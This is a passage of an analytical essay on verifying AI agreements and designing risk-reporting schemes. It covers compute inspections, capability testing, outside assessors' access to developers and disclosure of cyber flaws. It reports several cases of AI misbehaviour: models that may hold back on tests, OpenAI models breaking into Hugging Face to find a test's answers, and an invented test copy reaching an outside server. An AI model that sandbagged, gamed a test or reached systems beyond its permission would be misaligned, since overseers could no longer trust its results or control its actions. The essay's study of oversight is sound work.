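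That is about twice the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4. An agreement might require states to declare every training run of 10^25 operations or more. At 8 × 10^18 operations a second, the site could complete a hidden run of that size in about 14 days. If inspectors come every 90 days and the state has declared only the 60-day run, the remaining 30 days are enough for two hidden runs. The state would have to account for slightly more than half of those 30 days before inspectors could rule out even one.

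A small error in the efficiency figure can also hide a run, even from an inspector who has counted every chip correctly. If the chips really achieve 50%, the site finishes the declared work in 48 days and has 12 days left, enough for another 10^25 operations.

Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match the log. Suppose the state disguises its 14-day run as other work, so that about 24% of the entries in a 60-day log are false. An inspector who re-runs ten random entries has a 94% chance of picking at least one false entry. If the state spreads the run over so many sites that only 2% of entries are false, the chance falls to 18%. That is too low to deter the lie in the earlier example, where the violator gained from lying until the chance of exposure passed 25%.

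Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, and rivals would struggle to agree on one. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Training a model across thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering users' questions doesn't. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into groups (of 128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to keep monitoring the equipment.

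According to a 2024 review, most of the methods it covered still needed years of research. It estimated that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one version of a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and check its work. It also argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government can therefore offer useful evidence without waiting for better chips by allowing inspectors into its data centres, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors in.

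### Why a computing limit can miss a strong model

The declared run in the example is well below 10^26 operations. So were most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Anthropic's December statement, reported by IT之家. Inspectors could therefore account for every chip and confirm that nobody had passed 10^26, but still not know whether someone had trained one of the world's strongest models.

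A limit on computing also becomes weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that took the example site about 145 days and 10^26 operations to train could be matched there in 16 days two years later. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

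Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal view was quoted by thezvi, thinks log-perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that major algorithmic improvements would make the proposed institutions much less attractive. Such improvements seem to be happening at Anthropic, at least, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration.

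Reinforcement learning can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of its computing goes into having a model attempt tasks repeatedly. Rules that stop large pretraining runs but allow ordinary use may therefore still let a developer improve a model considerably. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining, but warned that future agreements might have to cover later training and use as well.

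Counting chips would still be worthwhile. A government that knew how many chips a rival had could estimate how many copies of a model the rival could run at once, but not how capable each copy was. The number of copies matters more as models take over research and hacking work.

### A test can prove an ability but not its absence

Outsiders have to test a model to learn what it can do, and they must first make sure they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the test in a secure part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. This setup could confirm that the model under test is the one the developer uses, without giving the tester a copy of the model or the developer a copy of the questions. They doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

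Brundage cites a comparable case of cooperation between rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out methods for monitoring each other's underground nuclear tests. Militaries might eventually test each other's AI systems similarly, though Brundage thinks they would need much stronger foundations first and suggests starting with companies.

Even with the right model, a tester can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. If the model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 failures in a row. An attacker who can make 300 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

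More attempts don't help if the tester's elicitation is weak. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software work, hacking and AI research.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably complete many hour-long software tasks if someone spent enough, for example by running it 1,000 times and choosing an answer by vote across the runs. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the method would be so expensive and impractical. But a government might be willing to pay, so an inexpensive test is a poor guide to what a state could do with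 the same model.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Kaplan warned, so a poor score may mean that a model lacks the ability, that the tester used weak tools, or that the model held back. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a misaligned model would have little reason to hold back, because people give weak models less work and fewer opportunities to cause harm. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might benefit if researchers underestimated it until a later opportunity arose.

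Under safety frameworks, developers often justify a release by arguing that a model's abilities are below some dangerous level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that existing tests are becoming too easy to support such arguments. It suggests using unsolved problems instead. These would be harder to exhaust, but a model's failure to prove a theorem is weak evidence that it can't break into a network. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to estimate the upper limits of what models can do when they are able to work for tens or hundreds of hours.

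A state can use a test to frighten a rival more easily than to reassure one. It can show that it has a powerful hacking model by demonstrating the model on a simulated network. To show that it has no such model, it can hand over the models it admits to having for the rival's experts to test. Even if the experts fail to make those models hack, the rival may still suspect that they missed something or that a better model exists elsewhere.

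### Asking people and checking their answers

Employees can reveal things that chips and tests don't, such as whether a company ignored an internal warning. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. But these people face the same pressures, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance of a report may be close to zero in a country that imprisons informants. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it stayed mostly hidden until scientists defected.

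For its 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. The company had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and whether METR had enough access to match the best results seen inside the company. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public can read the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

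METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers.

Asking for more detail was more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked about this, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company appears to have made an honest mistake, which nobody would have found if METR had accepted the first answer.

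METR couldn't check other answers. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in effective computing between models, a figure that takes better methods into account, but METR couldn't directly verify the estimates. Much of the review therefore depended on Anthropic answering in good faith. A dishonest developer could have given false answers with little risk of being caught in one interview.

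Some claims are too vague to check, even with full access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before the companies have made claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a good score reflects safe behaviour or training to pass the test. An auditor checking whether the risk of losing control is "low" has no agreed unit comparable to the kilograms an IAEA inspector uses to weigh plutonium.

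### The terms on which assessors get access

Third-party assessors usually have to negotiate with a developer to see its secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR published but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit its reports for approval.

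However, a company could leave the pilot unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. The published report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth began and then left. If five companies had started, each with a 20% chance of a result bad enough to make it leave, the chance that at least one left would be 67%. The report would then have covered only the companies with better results. Readers can infer little from a company's silence because, as Dye explained, they don't know whether it has anything to withhold.

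The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details. METR noted such changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot. For example, it offered them a silent exit and was reluctant to challenge some redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a rival or a government would probably have found them useful.

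METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to ETV Bharat. If a company stops cooperating, the assessor may have nothing left to assess, while the company can look for another assessor or do without one.

| Arrangement | What the assessor could see | What the company could hold back | What readers could learn about the gaps |
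|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | The full report, an internal review of it, written answers and one interview | Confidential information | Anthropic marked its cuts, and METR commented on them |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Top internal models and non-public information | Any non-public information, or everything by leaving | Only the cuts METR considered highly relevant |
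| Study of Anthropic's acceleration, autumn 2026 | Unreleased models' scores, training records and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | That most of the key evidence was missing, with a partial description |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined details | METR can dispute a cut publicly |

In the 2025 review, Anthropic made fairly small redactions, mostly about how it trained its models, and marked each one. METR compared the full and public versions and found that the redactions struck a reasonable balance. A report with no marked redactions isn't necessarily more open, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence that the company had summarised but not published. METR did not assess whether leaving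 this evidence out was appropriate.

The cuts were much larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

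McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is plausible, because an explanation of why one developer is speeding up may also show others how to do it. But he also called the information commercially sensitive, and readers can't judge how much of it was dangerous to publish. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

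METR said that, as a result, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This most affects readers who might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let the government check the evidence without giving it to other developers.

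Anthropic had the right to redact evidence, but it didn't control the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had not yet acknowledged.

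Anthropic has since set out more formal terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

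Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside assessors. METR has the highest, and most others get less. At the lowest level, an assessor investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report on those terms. To judge an outside review, a reader therefore needs to know whether the company could have stopped the assessor from publishing.

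Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own reviewers. A government under arms inspection doesn't usually choose its inspectors, although even the IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors.

An assessor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so the fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

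## What to report and to whom: designing a reporting scheme

An honest report can still do harm. If a developer explains how its model became good at hacking, rivals may copy the method. If it describes a software flaw the model has found, attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it. A government that learns how far ahead its rival is may speed up its own programme instead of feeling reassured. These dangers grow as reports become more accurate, unlike the danger of lies, which sceptics of voluntary reporting mostly worry about.

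AI hacking ability raises all of these problems. Two cases from 2026 can help us think about how to handle them, because one was an announcement that went largely to plan and the other was a disclosure that did not.

### How Anthropic announced Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but people inside and outside the company already knew about it. The model had been available internally for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Many of the organisations Anthropic had recruited to repair important software had been using it for several weeks, and the company was discussing its hacking ability with US officials, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). News of the model had also leaked in March, as LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing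 Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026) notes.

In the announcement, Anthropic said much more about what the model could do than about how to do it. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but Anthropic gave technical details only for some of those the software's makers had already fixed. One of these had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

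For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. In practice nobody can recover a long text from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly those words by April. The company also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

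Anthropic later gave more organisations access. For most of the new ones, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). In October 2026 Microsoft, one of the original partners, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single monthly batch, up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the usual number. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft credited AI bug hunting. Other companies' models also find flaws, so Mythos may account for only part of the increase.

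The announcement therefore gave defenders a head start without giving attackers a usable flaw or rivals a method. Rivals did learn that such a model was possible, which helps a developer decide where to spend its money. Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". That would give a Chinese official who read it more reason to race than to hold back. To reassure a rival government, Anthropic would have needed to disclose different information, such as who could use the model for attacks and who had to approve the attacks.

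### How word of the PHP flaws got out

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 a developer at the PHP Group, which maintains the language, noticed signs of a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody knew how to exploit the problem, and the group couldn't agree on a fix, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another company, Wiz, found a different attack two weeks later.

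Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it, and AI tools are shortening that period. But the PHP Group still needed time to write a fix and get it to the companies that package PHP for others, so it asked everyone involved to keep the flaw secret until 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what happened next. The entry for 17 October comes from Amazon, as reported in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*.

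| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, with a wrong severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project confirms that fixes are coming and moves them forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
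| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that had received the fixes in confidence, publishes software containing them |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes to everyone |

The consultant behind one of the first posts had no connection with PHP and later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a contact had told the consultant there was no embargo, and that the contact's source had said the same. Chainguard's chief executive defended its early release, saying that he had consulted several researchers and had made the fix public rather than giving it only to customers. But the release meant that an attacker could compare the repaired software with the old version and see what had changed.

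The first leak contained no technical details, but it showed attackers which software to search. So a report can help attackers even if it reveals only that a flaw exists.

The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

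Attackers had to adapt their method to each target, which probably limited the damage. The security company Hacktron found in its tests that frontier models could do this in hours, while the open models it tried couldn't do it at all. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* predicts that the gap will narrow. If it does, the next leak of this kind could be much more dangerous.

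Security professionals already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a message may be shared. Red limits it to the named recipients, amber and green allow wider sharing, and clear sets no limit. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the protocol isn't legally binding and depends on people wanting it to work. A label on the original PHP message might have stopped the consultant, who didn't know about the embargo, but it would not have prevented Calif's accident.

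A reporting scheme should therefore assume that some confidential reports will leak. It helps to have fewer recipients, shorter embargoes and an agreed plan for what to do after a leak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the PHP team had reserved the right to release its fixes early if details got out or attacks began.

### Who needs to know what

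One response to unequal knowledge is to share nearly everything. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research. If either side disliked something, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. This would end most arguments about who knows what. But it would give each side the other's best methods, so it could go badly wrong if either left the deal and used what it had learned.

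A less drastic answer is to send different reports to different readers. Kolt and colleagues would have developers tell only governments how they build and deploy their models. For hacking, this includes the location of data centres, known weaknesses in the software used for training, and whether the model is meant for offensive operations. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, accounts of incidents, and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, so none could benefit without taking part.

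Some facts fit more than one category. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it can also make the model more capable. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't offer a precise rule. They would also give other developers complete reports of break-ins at AI companies, which seems risky until the affected company has fixed the vulnerability the intruder used.

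Their scheme has no separate report for the public. METR took up a similar question in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025). According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted developers to share more about training and models they use only internally. Sensitive material could go to government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR also proposes "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks", meaning the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The public has a strong claim to know about it, since it would bear the consequences and elects the people who write the laws.

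| Recipient | What it has to decide | What it needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Which companies and laws to support | Overall ability, change since the last model, safeguards, incidents, and a list of what is missing | Unfixed flaws, attack methods |
| The developer's government | Whether to strengthen defences or delay a release | Full test results, models in internal use, security of the model's weights | Customers' data, unless an incident involves it |
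| Assessor | Whether the report is true | Raw results, the model without safeguards, access to staff | Details that don't affect any claim |
| Rival developer | Whether to slow down, and how to avoid the same accident | Incidents, safeguards, and pauses while they are still under way | Training methods, model design |
| Rival state | Whether an attack or a breach of an agreement is likely | Rules on military use, who gives orders, a contact for incidents, and evidence on any agreed limit | Flaws, targets, access to networks |

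The maker of the affected software needs the details of a flaw before anyone else does. Sending them to a government first is risky because its hackers may want to use the flaw. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit from this rule. The United States keeps some flaws secret for its own use. A scheme could reduce this risk by requiring AI developers to tell the software's maker no later than they tell a government.

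Governments also differ in how well they can protect and understand a report. Kolt and colleagues suggest judging a recipient by its security, technical skill, power to act and independence. They would let a developer send reports on hacking to a cyber agency and reports on biology to another, so a single leak would reveal less.

Whatever the public reads, rival developers and hostile states read too. The public version therefore has to be safe in anyone's hands.

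### When a report is due

If developers had to report only when they released a model, Anthropic would not have had to report Mythos Preview in April, because it didn't plan to make the model generally available. If they had to report when staff began using a model, Anthropic's report would have been due by about 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a report whenever a company puts a "substantially more capable or riskier" model to internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* also calls on developers to disclose dangerous capabilities in models the public can't use, though it acknowledges that transparency can sometimes weaken security.

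The problem with this trigger is that the developer decides whether a model is "substantially" more capable. A fixed date, such as the end of each quarter, requires no such judgement, but by itself it could leave a powerful model unreported for almost three months. The two work better together, because models that the developer decided were not substantially more capable would still be reported on the fixed date.

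Incidents should trigger their own reports, even when the models involved are still being tested. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company was running them on a hacking test with their tendency to refuse turned down, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models apparently went there to find the test's answers. One of them was unreleased, and a scheme that required reports only at release or every quarter would not have produced a prompt warning.

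Kolt and colleagues left open whether to use time limits or a capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test. A threshold would direct attention to the most dangerous models, but a developer could avoid crossing it by not running the test. The scheme would therefore have to specify which tests to run and when.

### Making two reports comparable

A large number of reported flaws may mean little unless the report defines what was counted. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by October 2026, but only 26 of its flaws had entered the US government's list of those that attackers were known to be using that year. A developer can make the same model look more or less dangerous by choosing whether to count every minor bug it finds or only confirmed, serious flaws. The form should therefore specify how severe a flaw must be, who has to confirm it, and whether ten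 versions of one bug count once or ten times.

Percentages have a similar problem. Mythos Preview turned 72.4% of the flaws it identified into working attacks, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, but this figure depends heavily on which flaws were in the test. The comparison on CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark, is easier to interpret. Mythos scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 66.6%, which at least shows how much Anthropic's best model had improved on the same test.

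Developers replace tests that become too easy, so scores from different years often can't be compared. Suppose a model scored 80% on last year's test and its successor scores 60% on a harder one. A reader can't tell from those scores whether the new model is better. If the developer also runs the old model on the new test and it scores 45%, the reader can see a 15-point gain. Each report should therefore include results for the previous model, tested again under the new conditions. Retesting also discourages officials from copying last year's answers, as some do with the biological weapons reports.

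Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for voluntary commitments that also apply to a reporting scheme. They want commitments to be precisely worded, suited to the company, and followed by a public progress report. It makes little sense, for example, to ask a company that does little model development for a detailed account of how it protects model weights. They particularly want companies to explain in their progress reports whether they changed their behaviour or were already doing what they promised.

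For a hacking report, "we test our models thoroughly" would be too vague. A precise enough statement would be "We will run 20 attempts on the named network before staff outside the test team use the model, and publish the number that succeed." Cotra complains that companies rarely make claims an auditor could confirm or refute. This is partly a drafting problem, which is easier to fix than the science of measuring risk.

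### Someone to answer for the report

When a report is signed only in a company's name, everyone inside can assume that someone else checked it. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, with possible prison sentences for knowingly certifying false ones, so they have good reason to ask awkward questions before they sign. An AI report could work similarly if the signatory had the power to order another test or stop the model's use. A junior employee who signs whatever managers supply gives readers very little assurance that the report is accurate.

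Personal responsibility can also make people write vaguely. Fixed questions limit this, because the signatory has to enter a number or explain its absence.

The signatory should also have to correct the report within a set time after learning of an error. A company that knowingly leaves an honest mistake in place is misleading readers on purpose. The old wording should stay visible next to the new, so that readers who relied on it can see what changed. Regulators should not treat every correction as an admission of wrongdoing. Anthropic revised parts of its 2025 report in response to follow-up questions from METR, and a company that expected punishment for each change would have resisted.

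### What stays out, and what silence means

Every developer will withhold something, so each report needs a note of what is missing, why, who has seen it and whether any conclusion depends on it. Such a note helps readers decide how much to discount the findings. METR put a short "redaction summary" at the top of its November review of Anthropic's risk report, explaining what Anthropic could remove and what METR could disclose about the removals. Anthropic's cuts to METR's larger study still drew criticism from one sceptic, who wrote that it was "missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

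Hashes are useful for details that will become safe to publish. But a company could publish hashes of ten predictions and later reveal only the two that came true, so it should promise to reveal all of them by a certain date. Readers can also guess the hidden text if it is short. Someone who sees the hash of a number between 1 and 1,000 can calculate all 1,000 hashes and find the match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this.

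What a state withholds can itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. A state that normally reports how many flaws it holds would send a similar signal if it left the entry blank in a tense year. It is safer to decide in advance which entries to keep secret and to withhold them every year.

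For entries that aren't always secret, the form should distinguish "not tested" from "tested, result withheld". By Ronald Dye's analysis of silence, developers with bad results could otherwise hide among those that had never run the test. They can't do this if they must tick one box or the other and an assessor can check the test logs. Readers can then reasonably suspect the worst of a withheld result. A developer could still avoid that suspicion by not testing, which is another reason for the scheme to require certain tests.

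Silence should also have a consequence that everyone knows in advance. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI includes a modest version of this. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

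The body that runs a wider scheme could go further by asking a developer about a missing entry, then publishing the fact that the developer hadn't answered, and then no longer sending it other companies' reports. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a kind of bond, which developers pay when they join and get back gradually while they take part in good faith. Between rival states, a missing report should lead first to a call to the contact point. An official may just be late, and treating the gap as preparation for an attack could cause the misjudgment that reporting was meant to prevent.

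### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how a regulator can encourage confessions without encouraging violations. Suppose the fine for an offence is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. A company that stays silent pays $2 million on average. If the regulator charges companies that confess $1.9 million, confessing is slightly cheaper. Companies considering the offence still face almost the same expected penalty as before, and the regulator spends less on finding offenders.

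Discounts work less well when exposure has costs the regulator can't reduce. Suppose the company will also lose $5 million in business if the offence becomes public, however the news gets out. Silence then costs an average of $3 million (20% of $15 million), while confession costs $5 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. A complete waiver would make confession worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were above one third. This is a serious limitation in California, where the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million and a lawsuit or lost customers could cost far more.

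Keeping the company's name from the public reduces these other costs. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Frontier developers would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are only a few of them and, as Kolt and colleagues note, the details of a test may reveal whose it was.

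Leniency also can't get a company to report an incident it doesn't know about. It may even discourage companies from looking for problems, if those that find one must report it and those that don't look face no penalty. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect companies from legal liability for taking part in the scheme. This protection should depend on proper monitoring and prompt reporting, and it shouldn't cover deliberate violations. It should also end once investigators have started asking about an incident, so that companies don't wait to see whether anyone notices before they report.

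States can't count on similar leniency from their rivals, but outside help can sometimes make it easier to confess. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent that it had found in old bunkers, and the United States helped pay to destroy it. Albania had inherited the weapons from a fallen communist government and didn't want them. A state that still relies on a secret hacking tool or military AI system would find a similar offer much less attractive.

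### How many claims to check

An assessor rarely has time to check everything. Suppose a report contains 40 checkable claims, of which four are false, and the assessor checks ten at random. The assessor misses all four only if they all fall among the 30 unchecked claims:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

If four of a developer's 40 claims are false, checking ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 has a 95% chance. If only one claim is false, ten checks have just a 25% chance of finding it. That may be too low to deter a lie that brings the developer a benefit of 10, which it keeps even if caught, and a penalty of 40 if exposed. The expected penalty is then also 10, which only just cancels the benefit.

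These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, ten checks have a 42% chance of catching at least one of four false claims. An assessor without good access to the evidence may therefore learn more by examining a few claims closely than by skimming many.

A developer that lies will probably do so where it matters most, so the assessor shouldn't choose which claims to check entirely at random. Suppose five of the 40 claims support the main conclusion. The assessor could always check those five, plus five more chosen at random from the other 35. A false claim among the important five would then certainly be checked, while one among the others would have a 14% chance of being checked. The assessor should make the random choice after the developer has signed the report, because a developer that knows the choice beforehand can make sure those claims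 are true.

Checking the claims in a report won't reveal a dangerous model that the report omits. The form should therefore include claims about completeness, such as "we have no other model that scores higher on this test". The developer then has to lie to hide the model, and a single counterexample will expose the lie. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also builds assessments around specific claims that the assessor tries to verify or refute. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to undermine their developers during internal use.

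### A specimen report

The report below is the public version, for a model that staff have just begun to use. The developer, model, people and figures are invented.

| Entry | INVENTED SPECIMEN: public report on cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Larkfield AI, Heron 3 (unreleased) |
| Report | No. 7, 12 March 2027. Previous report: 11 December 2026 |
| Trigger | Staff outside the test team began using the model on 26 February. Report due within 14 days |
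| Signed by | R. Moreau, head of security, who can suspend use of the model |
| Test conditions | Refusals switched off. Up to 24 hours and $3,000 of computing per attempt |
| Complete attack on a 30-step simulated network | 7 of 20 attempts (35%; 95% confidence interval 18% to 57%). Heron 2, retested: 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Working attacks on 200 known flaws | 84 (42%). Heron 2: 46 (23%) |
| Network test with safeguards on | 0 of 20 attempts. The true success rate could still be as high as 14% |
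| New serious flaws found | Software makers have confirmed 31 and fixed 22. Hashes of the other 9 are attached. We will publish all 31 by 30 June or explain the delay |
| Not tested | Attacks on industrial equipment; experts working with the model |
| Incidents | On 2 March a test copy reached an outside server. We told its owner that day and the national cyber agency the next. We found no sign that it copied data |
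| Other models | We have no other model, released or unreleased, that scores higher on either test with refusals off |
| Correction | Report no. 6 gave Heron 2 a score of 52 on known flaws. In six cases it had found the answer online. The correct figure is 46 |
| Withheld | Details of the 9 unfixed flaws (their makers and the national cyber agency have them); test questions (the assessor has them); training method (commercial secret, seen by nobody outside). The assessor says no result here depends on the training method |
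| Questions declined | The assessor asked how much computing our next model will use. We declined to answer |
| Audit | The assessor chose 20 of the full report's 40 claims at random, confirmed 19 and found one error. Our draft dated internal use from 1 March; we corrected it to 26 February |
| Next report | 11 June 2027, or sooner after a new model or an incident |
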